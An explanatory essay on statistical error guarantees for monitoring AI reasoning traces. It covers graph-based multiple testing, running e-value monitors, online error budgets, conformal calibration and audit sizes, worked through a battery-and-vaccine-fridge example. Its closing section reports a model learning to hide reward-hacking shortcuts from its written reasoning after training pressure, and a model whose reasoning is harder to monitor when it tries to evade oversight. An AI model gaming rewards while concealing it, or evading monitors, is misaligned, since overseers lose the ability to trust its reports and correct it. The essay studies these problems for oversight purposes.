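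Applying the all-steps-must-pass gate at 5% to the conclusion and its ancestors limits this chance to 5% without DAGGER or TreeBH. The graph still helps, because it shows that an error in claim 8 needn't stop the advice. DAGGER would need an FDR limit of 1.25% to bring claim 7's threshold down to 5%. Claims 1 and 2 would then need p-values of about 0.3%, which take at least 319 past wrong claims to calibrate, compared with 19 for the gate.

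A limit on the expected number of false acceptances would also work, because each accepted false conclusion adds at least one to the count. *A New Approach for Large Scale Multiple Testing* (2018) gives a procedure for controlling this expected number on graphs, which tests parents before their children.

### Using these methods on model reasoning

Nobody appears to have published a test of DAGGER or TreeBH on AI reasoning traces. One of the closest applications, *GridAnchor* (2026), runs the related Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on the claims of AI agents that help operate energy systems. Its null hypothesis is that a claim is clean, so its FDR is the share of flagged claims that are clean, not the share of accepted claims that are false. It also corrects errors in order, replacing the forecasting agent's flagged claims with the last values that passed before rerunning and rechecking the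 next agent.

*BalanceRAG* (2026) uses a familywise procedure on a graph whose nodes are possible settings of a question-answering system, not claims. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a graph of claims. One of its targets is a per-output guarantee that the reasoning it keeps contains no false claim.

**P-values for steps.** Inherited errors make it hard to compute useful p-values. In the earlier example, the verifier assigned a risk of 0.30 to the wrong power draw, but risks between 0.02 and 0.06 to the four false claims that rest on it. If the calibration set consists of all the false claims from traces like this one, three in five have a risk of 0.05 or less. Claim 2, which is sound, also has a risk of 0.05, so its p-value would be about 0.6 and it would fail any reasonable test.

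Calibrating only on first false claims avoids this, but the resulting p-values are valid only for those claims. They are enough for the familywise method above and for the rule on a line, because the proofs for both use only the first false claims. But DAGGER's general theorem assumes a valid p-value for every false claim. A verifier that judges each claim by how well its premises hold up, as You and colleagues' does, might provide such p-values.

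DAGGER's threshold of 0.025 for claims 1 and 2 requires at least 39 past errors, or roughly twice as many if arithmetic steps and factual claims need separate calibration sets. *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (Perets and Mannor, 2026) cites guidelines of about 10,000 reference samples per hypothesis for 1,000 hypotheses at an FDR of 5%. Its method needs fewer samples because related hypotheses share information. A single trace needs far fewer samples, but similar kinds of steps could share information in the same way.

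A verifier that reads the whole trace may give every claim a higher score if the text sounds confident. This would make the p-values positively dependent, which DAGGER allows. But if the verifier detects a conflict between two figures and attributes the error to one of them, a higher score for one means a lower score for the other, and only the stricter version of DAGGER is safe. GridAnchor's false discovery guarantee assumes that the claims within each step are independent, but they share the same physics. The paper therefore treats the guarantee as a design rationale and checks error rates empirically.

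Combining evidence across the graph can make tests more sensitive, but it requires stronger assumptions. In *Smoothed Nested Testing on Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Loper, Lei and colleagues (2019) prove that this approach can control the familywise error rate, the FDR or the false discovery exceedance if the test statistics of true nulls are independent, or if one averages positively correlated normal observations.

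Like a rate that counts every ancestor, the parent-first rule is too strict when a conclusion has independent supports. If the model backs its advice with the energy calculation and a manufacturer's statement that this battery runs this fridge for 12 hours, the rule rejects the advice when either fails. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) notes that in scientific writing, an experiment and a theoretical derivation may similarly support the same law independently. Zhang and colleagues also found a model mixing two solution paths to a competition problem.

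An overseer could enter the conclusion in the graph twice, once for each line of support, and accept it if either copy passes. But this gives a bad conclusion two chances to pass, so the overseer needs a Bonferroni correction, testing each copy at 2.5% to keep the overall limit at 5%.

### Errors in the dependency graph

These methods were designed for graphs that scientists know in advance. In AI reasoning, a model usually constructs the graph, and it can get the dependencies wrong.

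As in coherent filtering, a missing arrow does more harm than an extra one. Suppose the graph omits the arrow from the power draw (claim 3) to the energy needed (claim 5). The check may flag claim 3 but test claim 5 as if it depended on no other claim. Claim 5 probably passes because its arithmetic is correct. If claims 1, 2, 4 and 6 also pass, DAGGER's threshold for the advice is 0.30. DAGGER's guarantee holds on any graph if every false claim has a valid p-value. But a verifier that mainly detects local errors won't provide one for claim 5, and without the arrow nothing else keeps claim 5 from passing.

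Models omit such links fairly often. In *Prove What You Can*, the model's reasoning relied on a support it hadn't listed in 11.6% of the steps the prover rejected and 1.7% of those it accepted. Among steps that combined several inferences, the figures were 25.5% and 4.2%. A prover can catch many of these omissions because the step doesn't follow without the missing support. A language model acting as the verifier might fill the gap itself and accept the step.

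*SearchAtlas* (2026) compared model-drawn graphs of AI web searches with 100 graphs that people had checked. On average, the model found 85% of the true links, and 90% of the links it drew were correct. Both figures were about 79% for the links most relevant here, those showing which evidence a step used. These graphs are much larger than the fridge trace, averaging 58 nodes on one of the datasets, so they are a harder test than a short calculation.

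Extra arrows can keep sound claims from passing. An arrow from the daily figure to the comparison in claim 6 would make the advice depend on a number it doesn't use. Even a redundant arrow changes DAGGER's thresholds. The power draw already supports claim 6 through claim 5, so a direct arrow adds no constraint, but it would change how DAGGER divides claim 6's counts among its parents and lower the threshold for claims 1 and 2 from 0.025 to about 0.017. Ramdas and colleagues exclude redundant arrows, so an overseer should remove them before testing.

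One can also test an arrow by experiment. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (2026) replaces a term in a premise with an invented word, has the model reason again, and checks whether a given step changes. For the fridge, one could change the stated power draw and see whether the model's figure for the energy needed also changes. Rewording alone can change a step, so the audit compares the results with those of simple rephrasings.

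Such an experiment tests what affects the model's output, which can differ from what a claim logically needs. If the model had memorised "8 kWh" from a similar question, the figure might stay the same when the power draw changes, even though the written argument calculates it from the power draw. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) therefore treats the graph as part of the output and not as a record of the model's hidden reasoning. Whether the advice follows from its premises depends on the written argument, so an overseer checking this should keep the arrow from the power draw even if changing the power draw doesn't change the model's answer.

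## Judging a trace while it is still being written

Most of the checks so far apply to a finished trace. An overseer who watches the model write can stop a bad trace early, which saves computation and may prevent damage if the model is an agent that acts as it writes. But the overseer makes a decision after every step, and each decision is another chance to stop a sound trace.

### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

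Suppose a verifier marks each new step as clean or suspicious, and each step in a sound trace has a 10% chance of being marked suspicious. An overseer who flags a trace only when its last step is marked suspicious has a false alarm rate of 10%. One who checks after every step and stops at the first suspicious mark will stop $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%, of sound eight-step traces if the marks are independent. Marks on neighbouring steps often agree, which lowers this rate, but it can't fall below the 10% for checking a single step.

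A simple remedy is to calibrate on whole traces. The overseer records the highest risk score that each past sound trace reached at any step, and picks a threshold that only 5% of those scores exceed. This controls false alarms, but it ignores how evidence builds up, because three fairly suspicious steps count for no more than one.

### A running score

A running score can combine the evidence from all the steps. It starts at 1, and after each step the overseer multiplies it by

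$$\frac{\text{chance of this mark in a failing trace}}{\text{chance of this mark in a sound trace}}.$$

If half the steps in failing traces look suspicious, a suspicious mark multiplies the score by $0.5/0.1 = 5$ and a clean one by $0.5/0.9 = 5/9$. In a sound trace the average factor is $0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 5/9 = 1$, so the score has no tendency to grow. The overseer flags the trace when the score reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% limit on false alarms. The fridge trace, with its wrong power draw in claim 3, might go like this:

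| Claim | Mark | Factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Battery stores 12 kWh | clean | 5/9 | 0.56 |
| 2. 90% is usable | clean | 5/9 | 0.31 |
| 3. Fridge draws 0.8 kW | suspicious | 5 | 1.54 |
| 4. 10.8 kWh is usable | clean | 5/9 | 0.86 |
| 5. Fridge needs 8 kWh | suspicious | 5 | 4.29 |
| 6. Supply exceeds need | suspicious | 5 | 21.4 |

The alarm comes at claim 6, before the model has advised anyone to leave the vaccines in place.

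The 5% limit follows from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. It guarantees that for a sound trace, the chance that the score *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however long the trace is. The score is like the money of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets at each step that the trace is failing. If the trace is sound, every bet is fair. The gambler quits on reaching 20 units, or at the end of the trace. No quitting rule can make a profit on average from fair bets, so the gambler leaves with one unit on average. If a share $p$ of such gamblers reach 20, that average is at least $20p$, because nobody's money can be negative. So $20p \le 1$, and $p$ is at most 5%. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin.

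The actual false alarm rate is usually lower than the limit. With independent marks, only 2.3% of sound eight-step traces would ever reach 20 in this example. De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026) account for the gap exactly in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*. It comes partly from scores that jump past the threshold (to 21.4 or 25, for example) and partly from traces that never reach it but end with a score still above zero. An overseer who commits to a maximum length can use a lower threshold, but monitoring past that length could then push the false alarm rate above the limit.

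The proof also assumes that the probabilities are correct given everything the verifier has already reported. If the factors average slightly more than 1 in sound traces, the errors multiply across steps. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) proves a bound in which the limit grows by a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ for each step whose average factor exceeds 1 by $\varepsilon$. If the excess is 5% at each of 20 steps, a 5% limit becomes 13%.

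*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of the same form to monitor coding agents. Its marks come from readable rules, such as "the agent repeated an earlier action and the tool call failed", which an algorithm selects and combines using past runs. On a set of software repair tasks, the monitor saved 34% of the tokens but stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. The share of correct outputs rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, so almost four in five of the remaining outputs were still wrong.

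### E-valuator

E-valuator, Sadhuka and colleagues' monitor for AI agents, applies this idea to verifiers that give numerical scores. Its null hypothesis is that the run will succeed. After each step it compares how likely the whole sequence of verifier scores so far would be in a failing run and in a successful one. Nobody knows these two probabilities, but Bayes' rule gives their ratio as

$$M_t = \frac{\Pr(\text{fail} \mid \text{scores so far})}{\Pr(\text{succeed} \mid \text{scores so far})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{succeed})}{\Pr(\text{fail})}.$$

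A simple classifier for each step, trained on past runs, estimates the first fraction, and the overall success rate gives the second. If 80% of runs succeed, $M_t$ reaches 20 when the estimated chance of failure is 83%. Sadhuka and colleagues prove that when $M_t$ uses the true probabilities, no other valid score of this kind has a logarithm that grows faster on average in failing runs.

E-valuator sets its threshold from past successful runs instead of using $1/\alpha$, because the classifiers are imperfect. It sets aside some of these runs, records the highest $M_t$ in each, and picks a threshold that holds the false alarm rate to a chosen level with high confidence. The experiments split an overall limit of 5% into a 4.5% false alarm rate and a 0.5% chance that the set-aside runs give too low a threshold. This split requires at least 116 successful runs for this step. With fewer, E-valuator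 never raises an alarm.

The experiments covered six datasets of mathematics and general questions, with two tool-using agents and Claude Sonnet 4 as a step-by-step reasoner. E-valuator kept to its false alarm limit on all six. These are the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, at a very lenient limit of 40%:

| Method | False alarm rate | Failing runs caught |
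|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

On competition mathematics, at a 30% limit, E-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. Stopping runs early also lost some correct answers. In one setting, it cut token use by 16%, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

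Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found less reason to prefer the running score. They compared E-valuator with a single threshold calibrated on whole traces. On competition mathematics, the single threshold flagged wrong solutions after about half their steps on average, much earlier than E-valuator did. These averages cover only the failures each method caught, so a method that also catches difficult cases late will look slower. A version of E-valuator with the uncalibrated threshold $1/\alpha$ exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on solutions by a small Mistral model.

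The quality of the verifier may explain much of the disagreement. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests on harmful text, the simple threshold caught more when the verifier had been trained specifically for that task, while calibrated E-valuator caught more with a general-purpose verifier. Accumulating evidence, as E-valuator does, should help most when each score is noisy. An overseer with a strong verifier can reasonably start with the simple threshold.

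### Limiting missed errors instead

A limit on false alarms still does not guarantee a limit on missed errors. The verifier in the worked example misses 27% of failing eight-step traces, again assuming independent marks.

If the overseer swaps the two hypotheses, as Sadhuka and colleagues suggest, the score measures evidence that the trace is sound, and the trace passes only once the score reaches 20. In the example, a clean mark now multiplies the score by 1.8 and a suspicious mark multiplies it by 0.2, so an eight-step trace passes only if its first six steps are all marked clean.

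| Rule | Sound traces not accepted | Failing traces accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flag when evidence of failure reaches 20 | 2.3% | 27% |
| Accept when evidence of soundness reaches 20 | 47% | 1.6% |

The second rule is much safer for the nurse, but almost half of the sound traces need review. The swapped test also can't be used to decide when to halt a bad run, because it stops early only to accept. Schirmer and colleagues keep the alarm but set its threshold so that it misses few failing traces. When the limit on misses was strict, this also caused many false alarms, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems.

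### Deciding when to stop extending an argument

A monitor can also control how much reasoning the model produces. Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, builds a dependency graph one claim at a time, adding each claim after the claims it depends on. It scores the risk of the whole graph after each addition. When the score passes a calibrated threshold, it stops and returns the graph as it was before the last addition.

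The method can provide either of two kinds of coverage. "No-false" coverage limits the per-output error rate, which is the chance that the returned graph contains any false claim. "No-miss" coverage limits the chance that the graph leaves out a true claim. For the fridge trace, a no-false output should stop before claim 3, the wrong power draw. A no-miss output has to continue to claim 4, the usable charge, so it also includes claim 3. No-miss coverage suits someone who would rather sort out a few errors than lose sound steps, but not a nurse who acts on the output directly.

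Both guarantees depend on nested generation, meaning that each graph contains the one before it. A false claim stays in every later graph, so the method can return a flawed graph only if it first accepted the earliest flawed one. For the no-false aim, it is enough to calibrate on the score of the earliest flawed graph in each past trace that has an error. For the no-miss aim, calibration uses the smallest graph that contains all the true claims. This aim also requires that the score never fall as the graph grows, because an early peak could stop the model before it reached that graph. The method ensures this by adding a fixed amount to the score for each claim, large enough to outweigh drops in the learned part of the score.

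At a 10% limit, between 89.9% and 92.1% of the no-false outputs were free of errors, but they were short:

| Dataset | Claims kept, no-false | Claims removed, no-miss |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 35% | 7% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 27% | 4% |
| World-knowledge questions | 25% | 10% |

*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* also compares control during generation with pruning a finished graph, which is the approach of Rubin-Toles and colleagues. In this test, the model rewrote a step when the graph became too risky and then continued. With Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school problems, control during generation corrected 43% of the wrong answers and spoiled 16% of the right ones, while pruning afterwards corrected 12% and spoiled 70%. Control during generation did better on both measures for all three models on both mathematics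 datasets, although two of the models had only 50 questions per test. It also used up to 8% fewer tokens.

The paper reports an average improvement in accuracy of 18.77%, but that number is the share of wrong answers corrected minus the share of right answers made wrong, averaged over the six comparisons. Because the two shares have different denominators, their difference is not a change in accuracy. With Llama, where 43% of wrong answers were corrected and 16% of right answers were made wrong, accuracy would rise only if the model initially got fewer than about 73% of its answers right. The evidence that intervening early works better than pruning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it works better than leaving the model alone.

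### Error budgets for a stream of traces

An overseer may also have to judge a stream of traces, deciding on each before the next arrives. Benjamini-Hochberg can't do this because it needs all the p-values at once. Online FDR methods instead give the overseer an error budget. Each test uses some of it, and each acceptance adds some back, since a longer list of accepted traces can contain more errors without increasing the proportion that are wrong.

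LORD++, a refinement of the LORD method, works this way. The null hypothesis is that the trace is flawed, and the overseer accepts trace $t$ if its p-value is at most

$$\alpha_t = s_0\gamma_t + (\alpha - s_0)\gamma_{t-\tau_1} + \alpha\sum_{j \ge 2}\gamma_{t-\tau_j}.$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting budget, $\tau_j$ is the position of the $j$-th accepted trace, and the weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ add up to 1 and determine how quickly the overseer spends each amount. Only acceptances before trace $t$ count. With an FDR limit of 10%, a starting budget of 0.05, and weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, five traces might go like this:

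| Trace | Threshold | p-value | Decision | Total spent / number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.010 | accept | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.300 | flag | 6.3% |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.015 | accept | 4.1% |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.040 | accept | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.350 | flag | 7.3% |

The last column shows the estimated false share, which the rule always keeps at or below 10%. Trace 4 passes only because the overseer had accepted traces 1 and 3. If the stream had started with ten flagged traces instead, the threshold for the eleventh would be about 0.00002, and almost nothing could pass. Weights that shrink more slowly reduce this effect.

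*Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) uses later findings to recover some of the budget. Testing a sound trace can't produce a false acceptance, so once a reviewer confirms that a trace was sound, the overseer can reuse the budget spent on it. If a reviewer confirms that trace 2 was sound before trace 3 arrives, half of trace 2's 0.0375 goes to trace 3, whose threshold doubles to 0.0375. Feedback may arrive late or cover only some of the traces.

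On four datasets unrelated to AI reasoning (job candidates, diabetes, incomes and aircraft noise), with an FDR limit of 30%, the paper's best method found between 15% and 68% of the cases it was looking for, while LORD++ found at most 1.2%. Some of the gain came from choosing the best of three prediction models as the stream went on, whereas LORD++ used one picked at random each time. In a separate simulation with strongly correlated blocks of ten cases, the basic feedback methods exceeded their FDR limit, and only versions adjusted for dependence stayed within it. An overseer could exceed its limit in the same way during a run of questions about the same unusual fridge.

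A limit on the average over a stream protects whoever bears the total cost, such as an insurer that covers all the clinics. A few clinics, such as those with an unusual fridge, can still get a high share of bad advice while the overall share stays low.

Protection can also depend on when a clinic asks. With the weights above, if the overseer accepts the first 20 traces and reviewers promptly confirm that all of them are sound, the feedback rule raises the threshold for the 21st to 1. That trace passes whatever its p-value, so the clinic that asked the 21st question has no protection. If the trace is wrong, only one of the 21 accepted traces is false, which is well within the 10% limit.

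## Checking that the promised rate holds in use

A calibrated check can exceed its promised error rate without anyone noticing, because the errors it accepts look like any other accepted claim. To catch this, an overseer has to keep drawing random cases from current use and have experts examine them. The table lists what to look for, starting with what is easiest to check.

| What to check | Sign of trouble |
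|---|---|
| Enough cases | The check accepts nothing, or the audit is too small to detect a broken limit |
| Same kind of cases as in calibration | The share of flagged traces changes, or audited errors clearly exceed the limit |
| Similar risk across groups | Errors cluster in one kind of question |
| Correct labels | A second expert overturns many of the first one's labels |
| Complete reasoning | Outcomes reveal shortcuts that the traces don't mention |

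### How many cases an audit needs

A conformal limit of $\alpha$ needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration traces. An audit to check that limit needs about three times as many outputs, even if none contains an error. If a share $p$ of outputs contains an error, the chance of finding none in $n$ random outputs is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 1\%$, this chance drops below 5% at $n = 299$, so about 300 audited outputs without an error support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

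| Rate to support | Fewest calibration traces | Audited outputs needed, if none has an error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

If the audit turns up a single error, supporting a rate below 1% takes 473 outputs instead of 299.

The promised rate is also unreliable with the smallest permitted calibration set. With 19 traces and a 5% limit, there is up to a 13.5% chance ($0.9^{19}$) that the threshold's real error rate is above 10%. With 199 traces, that chance is below 1%.

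A check that keeps as many claims as its limit allows will have an error rate close to that limit. If the limit is 5%, no audit of a reasonable size can show that the rate is below it, but an audit can show that the rate is well above it. In an audit of 200 outputs, 16 errors is a sensible threshold for raising the alarm. The audit would find at least that many only 4% of the time if the true rate is exactly 5%, but about 86% of the time if the rate has risen to 10%. An overseer who has to prove that the rate is below 5% should calibrate the check to a stricter limit. Four or fewer errors in 200 outputs would be enough proof, and an audit would find that few about 63% of the time if the true rate is 2%.

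Which cases to audit depends on the promise. Testing the clinic's promise means auditing accepted recommendations, excluding outputs from which the filter removed the advice. Testing a limit on the false acceptance rate means auditing wrong traces, including those the check flagged. Supporting a false acceptance rate below 5% takes 59 wrong traces, none of them accepted. If one trace in ten is wrong, experts have to read about 590 traces to find that many.

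### When the cases change

Calibration assumes that new cases are exchangeable with old ones, and a new model, task or prompt can break that assumption. Cheung and colleagues tested this by training a verifier and calibrating CROP, their method for keeping the start of a trace, on arithmetic expressions, then applying both to grade-school word problems. With a 5% limit, 14.8% of the kept stretches contained an error. In the opposite direction the figure was 5.1%, so the error rate can stay close to the limit after a transfer, but this isn't guaranteed.

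The overseer can detect some changes before anyone labels a new trace. If the check flagged 17% of traces during calibration and now flags 30%, the cases or the model have probably changed. A drop to 6% is just as suspicious, because a new model may make fewer mistakes or may make the same mistakes in prose that the verifier is more likely to accept. The overseer needs labelled cases to tell which has happened, so it should calibrate again on fresh traces after any change of model, prompt or verifier.

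A cheaper remedy exists when only the mix of cases has changed. Suppose 80 of the clinic's 100 calibration traces are short and 20 are long, but in current use half are long. Each old trace can then get a weight equal to how common its kind is now, divided by how common it was in calibration. A short trace gets $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and a long one $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. If 2 of the short traces and 3 of the long ones fail at some threshold, the plain failure rate is 5%, but the weighted one is

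$$\frac{2 \times 0.625 + 3 \times 2.5}{80 \times 0.625 + 20 \times 2.5} = 8.75\%.$$

The weighted formula then adds the new trace's weight to both the numerator and the denominator, where the ordinary formula adds 1. If the new trace is long, the result is 11%.

Reweighting assumes that long traces are as likely to fail as before, and that only their number has changed. It can't correct for a new model that makes different mistakes, or for a kind of question that never came up in calibration. It also wastes data, leaving these 100 weighted traces worth about 64 unweighted ones by a standard formula for effective sample size.

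### Reweighting and Benjamini-Hochberg

The same weights can go into conformal p-values:

$$p = \frac{w_{\text{new}} + \text{weight of past cases that score at least as high}}{w_{\text{new}} + \text{weight of all past cases}}.$$

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate (FDR) for unweighted p-values if the cases are exchangeable, because the p-values are then positively dependent. Weights can destroy this dependence. Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès, who developed a selection method for weighted p-values, found no violation of the FDR limit in their experiments but left open whether one could occur. Lim (2026) gives a counterexample in *Almost Controlled*. With 80 calibration cases, a batch of eight and a 10% limit, the FDR is 11.36%, a figure verified by computer in exact arithmetic.

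The failure comes from a few calibration cases with very large weights. If a calibration set happens to contain few of them, the p-values of wrong claims come out too low. The same shortage can push a group of sound claims with identical p-values just below one of the procedure's thresholds. Accepting that group loosens the cutoff for all the other claims, including the wrong ones whose p-values are already too low.

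In the counterexample, the largest weight is 137 times the smallest. The worst case that Lim found in numerical searches had an FDR of about 1.5 times the limit, and it needed a weight ratio of about ten times the number of calibration cases. For milder weights, with a ratio $B$ of at most a tenth of the number of calibration cases $n$, the excess in those searches always satisfied

$$\frac{\mathrm{FDR}}{q} - 1 \le 0.17\sqrt{\frac{Bm}{nq}},$$

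where $m$ is the size of the batch and $q$ the limit. With a batch of eight, 199 past cases, a 10% limit and the clinic's weight ratio of 4, the FDR could be about 12.2%. Running the procedure at 8.1% instead of 10% would allow for this.

The formula is an unproven rule of thumb, and Lim didn't repeat the searches at lowered limits. A proven version exists but needs far more data. For a batch of 100 and a 10% limit, the proved excess falls to 30% only when $n/B$ reaches about 38,000. If all the claims in a batch must meet the same standard, Jin and Candès's own selection method is the better choice because its guarantee is exact.

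Imperfect reweighting is a much smaller risk than an unnoticed shift. Going from 10% to 11.4% or 12.2% is a small breach compared with the jump from 5% to 14.8% that Cheung and colleagues saw when they ignored a change of task.

### Averages that hide a risky group

A limit that holds on average can still fail for one group, such as clinics with unusual fridges. Cheung and colleagues compared CROP's results across groups at a 5% limit. The first four rows below combine arithmetic and word problems, and the rest split the arithmetic problems by difficulty.

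| Group | Kept stretches with an error |
|---|---|
| 2 to 5 steps | 2.8% |
| 6 or 7 steps | 4.8% |
| 8 or 9 steps | 4.8% |
| 10 or more steps | 9.7% |
| Difficulty 3 | 2.3% |
| Difficulty 5 | 2.2% |
| Difficulty 7 | 5.6% |
| Difficulty 10 | 7.3% |

Long traces and hard problems seem to have more remaining errors mainly because the model makes more mistakes on them. Of the longest traces, 27.4% had an error somewhere, compared with 11% to 14% of the shorter ones. After the check, 9.7% of the longest traces still had an error, which is about 35% of those that were flawed. For traces of six to nine steps, that share was between 36% and 42%. On the arithmetic problems, roughly half of the flawed traces kept an error at difficulties 7 and 10, and the share was no lower on the easier ones. So CROP met its limit on easy problems because the model made few mistakes there, even though the check was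 no better at catching them.

This affects which promised error rate an overseer can apply to a new group. The per-output rate rises with the number of flawed traces, while the false acceptance rate may stay about the same. A clinic with an unusual fridge should therefore ask how often the model makes mistakes about such fridges, even if the verifier works as well as before.

Cherian and colleagues found a similar gap in short biographies. After they filtered with a single threshold, biographies of people who probably appear less often in the model's training data were substantially more likely to contain an error.

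The usual remedy is to calibrate each group separately, with its own threshold. The proof for whole traces then applies within each group, but every group needs enough calibration traces of its own. If one question in twenty concerns an unusual fridge, the clinic needs about 380 past traces to collect the minimum of 19 for a 5% limit. The check will also remove more from the risky group in order to give it the same protection.

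Groups may overlap, since a question can concern both an unusual fridge and a long power cut. Cherian and colleagues therefore set the threshold for each question by adding one term for each group it belongs to, and they fit the terms so that the promised error rate holds within every group. Guaranteeing the rate for every individual question would require either strong assumptions about the data or removing nearly everything.

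The overseer has to choose the groups before looking at the calibration results and be able to tell which group a new case belongs to. Groups can be based on trace length or fridge type, but not on the position of the first error, because nobody knows that position when the check runs.

Small groups also produce false alarms. An audit of 60 long traces would find six or more errors 8% of the time even if the true error rate were 5%. An overseer should audit more traces of the same kind before treating one such result as proof that the group is risky.

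### When the labels are wrong

Conformal guarantees cover errors that annotators marked, which may differ from real errors. An ordinary audit can't reveal the difference if it uses the same labelling method as calibration. CROP's average error rate was between 4.3% and 5.1% on six datasets, some labelled by people, some by programs and some by stronger models. Cheung and colleagues warn that these similar rates don't mean the labels are equally accurate. A dataset whose annotators overlook a third of all errors could have the same average error rate.

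Experts make mistakes too, and these matter more as models improve. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a specialist's solution. They initially marked several of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong. When consulted again, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model had been right in every one of those cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50. A later check found that two more problems left a convention unspecified, so each had more than one acceptable answer.

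Chandra and colleagues describe rechecking answers that disagreed with the reference solution. Rechecking only disagreements can't reveal mistakes that the model and the specialist share. Such mistakes are possible here because some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems.

When a model is right 98% of the time, reference labels that are wrong in 4% of cases produce more apparent errors than the model does. A threshold calibrated on those labels will be too strict, as with the randomly flipped labels on image descriptions. Labels that miss real errors would loosen the threshold instead.

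Many projects use a language model to label steps because experts are expensive. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* reports that its automated judge of scientific reasoning agreed with experts at a Cohen's $\kappa$ above 0.7. This measure is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and 0.7 usually counts as good. Suppose the experts and the judge each mark 10% of steps as wrong. They would agree on 82% of steps by chance, and on 94.6% with a $\kappa$ of 0.7. In half of the remaining 5.4%, only the experts would see an error. The judge would therefore miss 27% of the wrong steps, so a promise to let through at most 5% of wrong steps would mean little if it relied on the judge's labels.

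The way to detect this is to have a second expert label a random sample without seeing the first labels or the verifier's scores. The sample must include outputs that the first annotator called clean. Suppose an audit finds errors in 5% of accepted outputs. A second expert then looks at 200 of the clean ones and finds errors in six, or 3%, while one in five of the original errors turns out to be sound. The corrected rate is

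$$0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.03 = 6.9\%.$$

Adjusting the reported rate in this way lets an overseer see how far off the guarantee is, but doesn't repair it. If the correction is large, the overseer needs to recheck the calibration labels in the same way.

### When the reasoning leaves out what drove the answer

Even perfect labels describe only the reasoning the model wrote down, which can differ from how it reached its answer or leave out the step that mattered.

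Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how training can cause this. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn a high grade without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. Words related to shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

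If those features track real shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled ($1.26 \times 36.4/11.2 \approx 4.1$), while the number of mentioned ones fell by about 10%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

What this does to an error rate depends on what the experts judge when they count errors.

| Rate | What experts judge | If the trace leaves out a shortcut |
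|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate for steps | Written steps | Doesn't count the missing step |
| Per-output error rate | Written claims | Counts the output as clean if every sentence is true |
| FDR and FDX | Written claims | Describe the text and not how the model worked |
| Conclusion error rate | The conclusion and its written ancestors | Still covers a false conclusion, but not a missing ancestor |
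| False alarm rate for runs that end correctly | The outcome | Keeps its meaning |
| Share of accepted advice that spoils vaccines | The outcome | Keeps its meaning |

The rates in the first three rows still describe the text correctly, but they are no longer evidence that the model worked soundly, which is often what an overseer wants.

This doesn't matter for some uses, because whether the advice follows from its premises depends only on the written argument. If an engineer confirms the three starting figures and the arithmetic is right, the battery will last, however the model arrived at its advice. The gap matters when a claim is about what the model did, such as "I looked up the power draw in the manual", or when an agent takes actions that its reasoning never mentions. Nobody can check either from the text alone, so the overseer needs records of what the model opened, ran or changed.

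Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Shah and Farquhar (2026), who work on safety at Google DeepMind, write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that they believe their team has helped move the field away from the view that written reasoning is often unfaithful. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, also notes that reading the reasoning has proved effective for detecting misbehaviour, but warns that this may not survive new training methods or larger models. Two months after Shah and Farquhar's summary, TNW (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model can also do much more without writing out any reasoning, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki says the company's ability to rely on this monitoring is "progressively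 diminishing".

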